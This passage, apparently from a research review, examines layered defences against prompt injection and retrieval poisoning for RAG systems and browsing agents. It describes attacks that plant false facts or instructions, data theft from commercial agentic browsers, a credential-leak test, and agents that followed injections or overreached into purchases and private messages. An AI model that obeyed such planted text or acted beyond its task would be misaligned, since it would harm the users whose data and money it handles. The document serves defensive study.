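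If the models disagree, the system discards the least trusted third of the documents and tries again. Mohanty and colleagues blame this retry for the rise from 56% to 62%, because the least trusted document may be the honest one. Their counts only partly support this. The retry discarded an honest document for 11 questions when there was no attack and for six when one document was planted, but never when three or more were planted. The panel may also have contributed, because its weaker models could outvote a stronger one, whereas the undefended system used only one model.

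On these questions, the second and third layers missed nearly everything that the first had missed. This is the worst case for layered defences, because the added layers barely lower the combined miss rate. The Cognitive Firewall held up much better against an attacker who made similarly small adaptations, perhaps because its guard checks what the agent is about to do, while every layer in TriShieldRAG depends on the documents. TriShieldRAG's failure under an adapted attack fits the pattern that Nasr and colleagues found in most of the defences they tested.

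### Judging each passage alone

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that their panel needed separate evidence more than it needed different models. They point to RobustRAG, a method that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage separately, then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. Nikolić and colleagues use the same principle when they send each review to the quarantined model separately.

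For multiple-choice questions, the method combines the answers by a simple vote. Let v₁ be the number of honest passages that lead to the right answer, v₂ the number that lead to the most popular wrong answer, and k′ the number of passages the attacker controls. Each of the attacker's passages has one vote, so the right answer is certain to win if

v₁ − v₂ > k′.

If seven honest passages support the right answer and one supports a wrong answer, the attacker needs at least six passages to have any chance. This holds whatever those six passages contain and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

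Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "Mount Everest". One version of the method counts the keywords in the separate answers, discards the rare keywords and has the model write a final answer from the remaining ones without access to any passage. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next word.

Xiang and colleagues calculated how often the guarantee holds when the attacker controls one passage in ten. For the two models in their main results, it held for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Without an attack, accuracy on short-answer questions was in most cases close to that of an ordinary retrieval system. Each question took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

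The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages, and it disappears when half of them are planted. Isolation would therefore not have protected TriShieldRAG when planted documents filled three or more of the five places. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker will rarely control many of the top results of a trusted search engine. Retrieving more passages also helps if the extra ones are not planted, because the attacker's share falls.

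Isolation causes a different problem for questions that need several passages. Suppose a user asks which company owns the maker of the earbuds. One page names the maker and another names its owner, so a model that reads either page alone cannot answer. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting a harder question into parts and protecting each part separately, but have not tried it.

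It is unclear how much isolation reduces accuracy. Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA under attack. Attacks succeeded only 1% of the time, but the system answered just 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for their own defence. In a repeat test on 30 questions, it answered 53% correctly with the same settings and 67% with a different voting threshold. They could not explain the gap between the two runs, so the 5% figure is poor evidence that isolation makes a system useless on such questions. Their version of RobustRAG also made 31 to 36 model calls per question.

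### From false facts to planted instructions

Most of these tests planted false facts, and the researchers behind *RAGuard*, *TRIS* and *TriShieldRAG* all treat injected instructions as a separate problem.

A false fact usually competes with accurate documents, but a model may follow an instruction that no other document supports. Xiang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack with one planted passage in ten. Without a defence, instructions succeeded 85% to 93% of the time on Natural Questions, and false facts succeeded 37% to 38% of the time. On another set of short-answer questions, the more successful kind of attack depended on the model. With RobustRAG, neither kind succeeded more than 15% of the time on any task. Isolation therefore works against instructions as well as false facts, at least when the attack tries to change an answer.

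Apurba and colleagues found that an instruction in one of five retrieved records changed the system's classification only 0.6% to 2.4% of the time, compared with 35% to 55% when that record was the only one retrieved. The other records seem to have diluted the attack, but Xiang and colleagues' undefended systems followed most of the instructions even with nine benign passages present. The two experiments used different models, tasks and attacks, so developers cannot count on other documents to protect an agent. An agent reading one shop page may also have no other documents to compare it with.

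Some layers look for signs that a malicious instruction may not contain. The memory check in *TRIS* looks for statements that contradict the model's knowledge, but an order to email an outside address contradicts nothing. The removal check in *RAGuard* compares answers, so it could miss an instruction that makes an agent act without changing its answer. The system by Kim and colleagues suits a browsing agent better because it measures a passage's influence on the proposed action. Checks for text written to get a page retrieved can also miss an attack when the user opens the page directly, because the attacker doesn't need to include such text.

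The way TriShieldRAG failed is more likely to carry over to browsing agents, because it depends on what the layers read. If the agent's model follows an instruction on the earbuds page, a second and third model that read the same page may also vote to follow it. These failures are evidence against relying on several models to judge the same text. But none of the experiments included a rule on actions, so they don't show how well a filter would work with a gate that blocks the email.

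## What a lower attack success rate leaves out

Layered defences can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still serve users badly. The ASR does not measure how much damage each successful attack does or how often users encounter attacks. Most tests also count an attack as failed when the system refuses to answer, even though the user gets nothing.

The overall attack success rate in LivePI, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, gives the same weight to sending a stranger a summary of the user's inbox as to giving away the user's cryptocurrency. The mix of cases also depends on what the team could build. The benchmark has 50 email attacks, because the team could combine ten ways of presenting an attack with five goals, but only four attacks through code repositories. A user might encounter the two kinds in quite different proportions.

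### Estimating expected harm

An estimate of expected harm puts the missing quantities back. For each kind of attack i, let n_i be the number of times the agent meets it in some period, s_i the chance that it succeeds, and d_i the average damage when it does. Let m be the number of legitimate tasks that the defences block or spoil, and c the average cost of losing one. Then

expected harm = Σ (n_i × s_i × d_i) + m × c

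where Σ means adding up the results for all kinds of attack. Security tests mostly measure s_i. Anyone deploying an agent has to estimate the rest.

The following numbers are invented. An agent carries out 100,000 tasks in a month and meets an attack in 100 of them. A successful attack costs the user £200 on average, and a blocked task costs £1 in wasted time.

| | Strict stack | Lenient stack |
|---|---|---|
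| ASR | 1% | 5% |
| Damage from attacks | 1 × £200 = £200 | 5 × £200 = £1,000 |
| Legitimate tasks blocked | 4% | 1% |
| Cost of blocked tasks | 4,000 × £1 = £4,000 | 1,000 × £1 = £1,000 |
| Expected harm | £4,200 | £2,000 |

The strict stack's attack success rate is a fifth of the lenient stack's, but it does twice as much harm. The strict stack would do less harm than the lenient one if the agent met more than 375 attacks a month, or if each successful attack cost more than £750. We therefore can't tell from the two rates alone which stack is better.

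Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about one in 100,000 of the web addresses they searched. BrowseSafe-Guard, one of the most accurate page filters, raised false alarms on 1.35% of clean pages. If an agent visited those addresses at random, the filter would flag about 1,350 clean pages for every page with an injection. Agents don't browse at random, and attackers would prefer popular pages, so the true ratio could be much lower. But where attacks are rare, a small difference in the false alarm rate can matter more than a large difference in ASR.

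The account averages losses, so it can miss a loss that would ruin one person. Exposure also depends on the defence, because attackers will write more attacks against an agent that is easy to fool. A comparison that holds n_i fixed therefore makes the weaker stack look better than it is.

### When a refusal counts as a success

The thesis by He on building regulations shows how refusals can produce an attack success rate of zero. It counts an attack as a strict success only if the answer contains the attacker's value, omits the correct one and is not a refusal. A separate measure, disruption, counts every response that lacks the correct value, including refusals. On 72 poisoned questions, switching on all three layers cut strict success from 15.7% to zero, but the system stopped answering in most cases and disruption rose from 52.8% to 88.4%.

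The answer check caused the refusals. In the main tests, its checking model never marked an answer as contradicted by a passage, only as unconfirmed. With all the layers on, the check withheld 76% of answers overall and 73% of answers to unpoisoned questions, so poisoning had little effect on how often it refused.

Before the attacks began, He decided that the defence would pass if the attack success rate was no higher than 10% and no more than half the undefended rate. Six of the seven combinations of layers passed, four of them by refusing 69% to 80% of poisoned questions. Those four also lost between 58 and 74 percentage points of accuracy on unpoisoned questions.

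A refusal can still be better than a wrong answer, particularly when the question is about the width of an escape stair. With the document list alone, 14.4% of responses to poisoned questions were wrong or incomplete. The full stack reduced that to 3.7% but refused 79.6% of the questions. On these questions, the full stack is the better choice only if a bad answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a refusal. Some building-safety questions may well meet that condition. A shopper's question about earbuds probably doesn't, and a shopper who was refused that often would stop using the agent.

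The same definition can also miss a successful deception. In three further cases in the thesis, a planted notice announced an invented 2026 amendment that changed one value in the rules. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said the amendment had replaced the original. None counted as a strict success, because each answer also mentioned the true value as the older rule. A builder following these answers would have used the false value. The thesis recommends publishing the share of questions answered, and the accuracy with refusals counted as wrong, alongside every ASR. These figures would reveal refusals, but detecting answers that accept a false amendment would also require checking which rule each answer presents as current.

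### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

A defence can also make the attacker's answer appear where it otherwise would not have. A filter might discard the honest passages, as the memory check in *TRIS* did, and leave the planted one with more influence. An overall attack success rate does not show this because it combines the attacks a defence prevents with those it introduces.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separated the two by running each question under four conditions: with clean and with poisoned documents, and in each case with and without the defence. The question, the attacker's chosen answer and the answering model stayed the same. If P is the share of questions where the defence removes the attacker's answer and J the share where it introduces it, the net reduction is

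N = P − J.

The clean runs reveal whether the defence makes the attacker's answer more common even when nobody has planted anything.

The tests used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages and the model Llama 3 8B. One defence was TrustRAG, which filters passages and then resolves conflicts between them and the model's own knowledge. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the number containing it stayed at 60. On clean documents, TrustRAG increased that number by 12. With five planted passages, it removed the attacker's answer from 65 responses and introduced it into one.

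These counts come from searching each response for the attacker's words, but a response can repeat those words in order to reject them. Dahal and Xiong therefore read all 40 changed responses and confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only six of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, TrustRAG's response mentioned the false answer while questioning it. TrustRAG therefore helped on balance, although it did introduce some attacks.

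The team also had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The table gives the results for Natural Questions with one planted passage, out of 100 questions.

| Defence | Responses containing the attacker's answer | Responses endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |
| KeywordAgg, adapted from RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
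| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

KeywordAgg looks slightly better than TrustRAG on the first measure and clearly worse on the second, so which defence a developer would pick depends on the measure. The instruction to be cautious did worse than no defence on both measures. On HotpotQA, it raised endorsement from 35% to 61%.

On 95 responses that people had also labelled, the judge gave a definite verdict for 69 and matched the human label on 64 of those. It gave a verdict much less often on whether TrustRAG's responses to clean questions were correct, with none for 147 of 200 responses on HotpotQA. How many correct answers TrustRAG loses, the m in the expected-harm formula, is therefore still unknown. The defences were also adapted from the published versions, so the ranking may not hold for the originals.

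### Interruptions in ordinary use

Zverev and colleagues report that in the MicroNet tests, SPIDES asked the user for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard for 0.22. SOPGuard asks less often partly because it ignores actions within one site.

Zhao and colleagues' gate interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls, or about 0.07 calls per task. It would probably interrupt more often on MicroNet, where many tasks involve private data and logged-in accounts.

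At these averages, someone who gave SPIDES 20 tasks like MicroNet's in a day would face about 37 approval requests. Answering them would take about 20 minutes at 33 seconds each, the median time people took with the best approval screen in a recent experiment. People in a hurry would decide faster and probably less carefully.

### How well people judge approval requests

The zero ASR for SPIDES depends on the assumption that the user refuses every request an attacker has influenced. Experiments with real people give little support for that assumption.

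In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

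Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

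Most of the improvement came from the extra information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about one in four unsafe requests.

In the formula a + r × h, where h is the chance that the user approves a harmful request, these results put h between 0.24 and 0.55 instead of zero. If a system sent every harmful action for review and allowed none outright, its ASR would equal h. SPIDES should have a lower ASR than that, because it hides most hostile text before the agent can act on it, and some attacks would need several approvals. The volunteers also had nothing of their own at stake. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas nearly all requests in ordinary use are legitimate, so people have good reason to expect that the next one will be too.

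Setting rules in advance does not obviously help users stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven, while people who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

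Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, so the rules seldom decided whether an action was allowed. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan's agent overreached without any attacker, and some people may have welcomed its initiative. Nearly everyone let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. The approvals were therefore not all mistakes, but they show that people often permit things they never asked for. ceLLMate avoids the later questions by fixing permissions at the start, but most of these participants avoided deciding in advance.

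People may also fail to notice an attack that needs no approval. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised, for example by hiding a note in a job applicant's CV to bias the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack. Warnings often increased their trust in the agent. The effective warnings interrupted the work and were quick to verify. These results are discouraging for the false claim that the earbuds were recalled, where the last protection is a shopper who doubts the agent's advice.

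Frequent approval requests can make all of this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, and some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In another 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. The sample contains only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how common automatic approval is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, and suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo.

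User fatigue links the layers in a way that tests with a simulated user cannot detect. A new layer that sends more actions for review raises r, and the extra requests may also raise h for every other layer that relies on the user. The stack could then stop fewer attacks than before, even though the new layer works correctly by itself.

### Delay, cost and filtering only when needed

Defences also take time and money on every task, even when no one attacks. SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per MicroNet task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent. Zverev and colleagues priced all the text at the full rate, without the discounts that providers give for repeated text, so actual bills could be lower. Much of the extra work comes from the quarantined model. UCM called it 8 to 34 times per task on average and SPIDES one to three times, because a SPIDES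 agent can ask for free text or inspect it directly. Planning ahead can be slower still. Baya took more than five times as long as an agent that used the browser step by step.

CausalArmor, Kim and colleagues' system, limits these drawbacks by running its compute-intensive filter only when outside text seems to be driving a risky action. The team tested it with a Gemini 3 Pro agent on 115 retail tasks in which an attacking model read the conversation and tailored its injections to it. Time is relative to the undefended agent.

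| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 1.00 | 88.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 65.0% | 1.06 | 72.7% |
| PiGuard, a classifier that screens all outside text | 55.1% | 1.16 | 5.6% |
| CausalArmor | 71.0% | 1.38 | 3.7% |

PiGuard and CausalArmor had similar attack success rates, but PiGuard lowered the agent's task completion rate by 18 percentage points and CausalArmor lowered it by fewer than three. CausalArmor was the slowest of the four, so it still added delay despite filtering selectively. Kim and colleagues did not include an always-on rewriting system in this test because the ones they had compared on another benchmark could not handle conversations.

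By the expected-harm formula, if one task in 1,000 encounters an attack, CausalArmor is worth its lost tasks when a successful attack does more than about 31 times the damage of losing a task. For PiGuard, the figure is about 220. The damage from an emptied bank account would easily exceed both thresholds, but the damage from buying slightly worse earbuds might not exceed either. These calculations leave out the delay, and the small drop in CausalArmor's completed tasks is uncertain.

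CausalArmor's overhead also depends on the attacker, and approaches that of filtering everything if many steps trigger the filter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid triggering it by spreading an instruction over several passages, so that each has too little influence. They recommend using the system alongside narrow permissions and user confirmation for high-risk actions.

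## Browsers in use: outside tests, real attacks and official guidance

Most of the experiments so far used agents that researchers had built or could modify. Outsiders testing a commercial browser can't switch its layers on and off. They can only watch what the agent reads and does, so their tests can reveal a gap in the browser's defences but not how much each layer contributes.

### What seven browsers let their agents do

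Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, wrote small web pages about an invented person called Alice. On one page they wrote that Alice liked cats, and in a frame embedded from another site they wrote that she liked horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An answer that included horses meant the agent had read the frame. When an agent failed to carry out a request, they repeated it at least three times in new chats. They used other pages to test whether the agents could read a second tab or type into a form.

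The table gives the main results. ChatGPT Atlas has two rows because its agent mode, which lets it act on pages, gave different results from its ordinary chat.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types into a page for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
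| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | Only by switching to agent mode |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data in this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read private data and then enter it elsewhere. Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could do both. Leo, Copilot and Firefox's AI Mode did not read embedded frames, even from the same site, and did not type into pages. Copilot was the only agent that freely read tabs from other sites, but it could not enter what it had read into an attacker's form.

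Firefox has the most restrictive design. When the user presses a "Summarize page" button, the browser writes a prompt containing the text of the outer page and shows it in the chat. The agent receives nothing else from the page, so no injection can give it access to an embedded frame. With several other products, Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had been trained to refuse. This matters because a better injection may overcome a refusal but cannot give the agent an ability it lacks.

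In Gemini, Claude and Comet, the simple injection failed because the model refused to follow it. Other layers might have stopped a stronger one. The researchers had removed one layer by setting Claude to act without asking the user. Anthropic provides another by blocking Claude from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Chrome's origin sets might keep an unrelated frame away from Gemini, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands hostile input.

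In Atlas, an outer page was able to steal the contents of a frame from another site, and a frame was able to steal from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying, because sites with private data often prevent other sites from framing them, but a page that displays private data may well carry framed advertisements from other sites.

Claude for Chrome was the only agent that could run its own code in a page, which SPIDES always forbids. It is a browser extension with access to every site, while the other agents are built into the browser. Claude and Atlas in agent mode also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

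Google gave Gemini the ability to type into pages in late January, while the tests were under way. The theft required two abilities, and Gemini had lacked only this one, so a single new feature put it in the riskier group. Later updates may have improved or worsened any of these results.

### How the companies responded

Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The researchers had shown data leaving Atlas, but with a simplified injection. According to a later University of Washington news release, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

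OpenAI's reason matters for layered defences because a company that accepts only reports of complete attacks will not hear about a missing layer until somebody has defeated all the others. Roesner and Kohlbrenner treat the agent's access to other sites as a weakness in itself, since attackers keep finding new injections. Trail of Bits had a similar experience in January 2026, when it demonstrated data theft in agentic browsers. The companies that make the browsers declined to coordinate disclosure, so Trail of Bits did not name the products.

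Wang and colleagues found that existing agentic browsers often move data between sites in ways the same-origin policy is meant to prevent, even in ordinary use with no attacker involved.

"Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in the university's release. The paper recommends that people avoid them for now, but on their project page Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome, and rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work through gifts. Others can check the ratings using the published test pages and prompts.

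### A test that all six products failed

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a June 2026 test by the security firm LayerX of six products, including ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. All six agents copied login credentials from a code repository where the user was logged in and sent them to the attacker. None flagged this as a violation of its rules. LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real credentials.

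According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. Three smaller companies, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not respond. LayerX recommends that browsers ask users before an agent reads from a logged-in account and let them limit what the agent can reach.

Comet and Claude had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injection a few months earlier, but those refusals turned out to be weak evidence of how they would handle a more elaborate attack. LayerX demonstrated one technique and gave no success rate, so its result cannot be compared with the low rates Anthropic reports from its own tests. It still shows that the same attack could defeat whatever defences were active in each product.

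### Injections already on the web

These researchers staged their own attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on live pages, which give a better idea of what an agent might encounter. They found 15,387 injections, most of them invisible to people, across 2,042 hosts (a host is roughly one website or server).

The team could recognise injections on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the general crawl, or about one in 87,000. Most of the other hosts in the sample came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which the team had searched specifically for injections. These hosts add variety to the sample but don't help to estimate how common injections are.

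The number of hosts probably also overstates how many people wrote injections. One template, an instruction for AI visitors to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, was on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Many operators probably copied it or installed the same software.

The table lists the aims the researchers inferred from the wording of the injections. One injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

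| Apparent aim | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
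| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Few of these injections seem able to do serious harm to someone using a browsing agent. Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft targeted the system's own instructions, and only four targeted secrets. Another 157 injections, listed under disruption in the table, were attempts to run commands such as deleting a database. Together, these two groups make up about 1% of the total, and most browsing agents could not run the commands.

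A larger number could mislead a shopper, for example by getting an agent to recommend the wrong earbuds. The injections include 1,040 that promote a product or other content and 502 that demand a positive review.

Just over half of the injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. Browsing agents that read page snapshots or screenshots would not normally see these, though automated scrapers may.

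In the team's summary tests, models followed injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Rates for some page formats were low partly because the full HTML or raw server response was often too long for the model, and 20% to 26% of those runs ended in an error. These errors are not evidence that the model resisted the attack. In six other runs, the model recognised the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning from the agent does not mean it has ignored the hostile text.

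Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. This is a problem for page labels, because most injections are not on the large, established sites that Nikolić and colleagues expect to adopt labels. Even among popular domains, shopping and job sites had higher injection rates than other kinds of site.

The crawl dates from October 2025 and largely misses pages behind a login, such as social media feeds, where a personal agent may do much of its work. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Attacks may therefore now be more common and more harmful than those in the sample.

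### No data on incidents prevented

No public data link a layered deployment to fewer real incidents. Khodayari and colleagues counted instances of planted text but did not count the people harmed by it. The outside tests show that an attack can work, and the companies' own figures measure how often attacks succeed in tests.

To find out whether a layer prevents incidents, a browser company would need to compare similar groups of users with and without it, counting how many injections their agents encountered and how many led to harm. At least one company can already count encounters, since Chen and colleagues drew more than 32,000 injections from pages that a deployed agent had read. Harm is harder to count, because a shopper whose agent recommended the wrong earbuds may never learn why.

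Comparing incident totals between products would not settle the question either. An agent that can make payments and send messages has more ways to cause harm than one that only summarises pages, and its maker has more reason to add layers. It could therefore have more incidents even if every layer worked well. A product may also have few reported incidents because it has few users or because attackers have not targeted it yet.

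### What public bodies ask for

Public bodies recommend layered defences, but they differ on which layers matter most. Writing for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C advises developers to assume that an injection could give an attacker direct use of the agent's tools, and to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards that restrict what the agent can do. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job if the remaining risk is too high.

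David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. On the shop page, an agent that had read the review could do only what the reviewer could do, so it could not place an order with the user's card. SPIDES is more lenient, because the user can still approve the order.

Marking outside text is a secondary defence, meant to make attacks harder. David C adds monitoring as a layer. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a log of failed tool calls may give early warning.

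David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, ranks prompt injection as the leading risk for applications built on language models. It gives such filters a larger role than David C does. Khodayari and colleagues cite its guidance to treat external content as untrusted and filter it for known injection patterns.

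Their own search shows a drawback of matching phrases. Of 27,860 matches in the general crawl, 57% were harmless, such as text in tutorials and documentation, so a browser that blocked pages on those phrases alone would have been wrong more often than right. OWASP cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. Its filtering advice also covers only one layer, so following it would not show whether a filter and a limit on actions work well together.

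In May 2026, the NCSC and security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published broader joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend "multiple, overlapping layers of security controls" and divide the work among the organisations that build, sell and run agents.

| Main audience | Recommended measures include |
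|---|---|
| Developers | A clear order of priority among instructions, controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and points where a person can intervene |
| Developers and vendors | Injection filters, a list of approved tools, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system |
| Vendors and operators | Fixed limits on actions, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, monitoring, and human approval for high-impact actions |

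The agencies want agents to consider how trustworthy each data source is, which page labels would make easier. But their recommendations are for organisations that develop or use agents, so the agencies don't ask an ordinary shop to label its reviews.

Consumer browsing agents already exceed some of the limits in this advice. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, but a browsing agent may work in a browser logged in to the user's bank. The agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. Chrome's list of sensitive sites follows that principle, but its pause before a purchase probably does not.

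The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They also suggest having redundant agents check one another's outputs. These checks between agents look weak in light of the retrieval experiments. The panel of models in *TriShieldRAG* showed that agreement means little if every model has read the same planted text.

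The agencies refer operators to Zero Trust Architecture, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, even from users and programs already inside the network. This principle supports the case for a gate on every action. But NIST wrote the document before browsing agents were in use, as general guidance for organisations designing their networks. It does not cover hostile instructions on web pages or set a test for combining filters with gates. Private companies can choose whether to follow it.

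The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For higher-risk uses, it recommends isolating the agent in a sandbox, denying network connections by default where possible, and allowing only those the task needs. It also tells organisations to consider logged-in sessions when assessing the damage a compromised agent could do.

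For a browsing agent, these measures would resemble ceLLMate's limits on web requests and have the same drawback for a user who wants to compare unfamiliar shops. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, the advice is for people who design and run these systems in public bodies and organisations of any size. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the advice and, DIGIT reports, expects good practice to change as the evidence develops.

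The NCSC's advice and the joint guidance are not legally binding. The joint guidance recommends that developers evaluate agents throughout development and that operators arrange regular security assessments, including attacks by testers. But the recommendations on layered controls and testing do not include comparing a full stack with its best single layer. An organisation could install several overlapping filters, test the finished system regularly and still not know that the filters all miss the same attacks.
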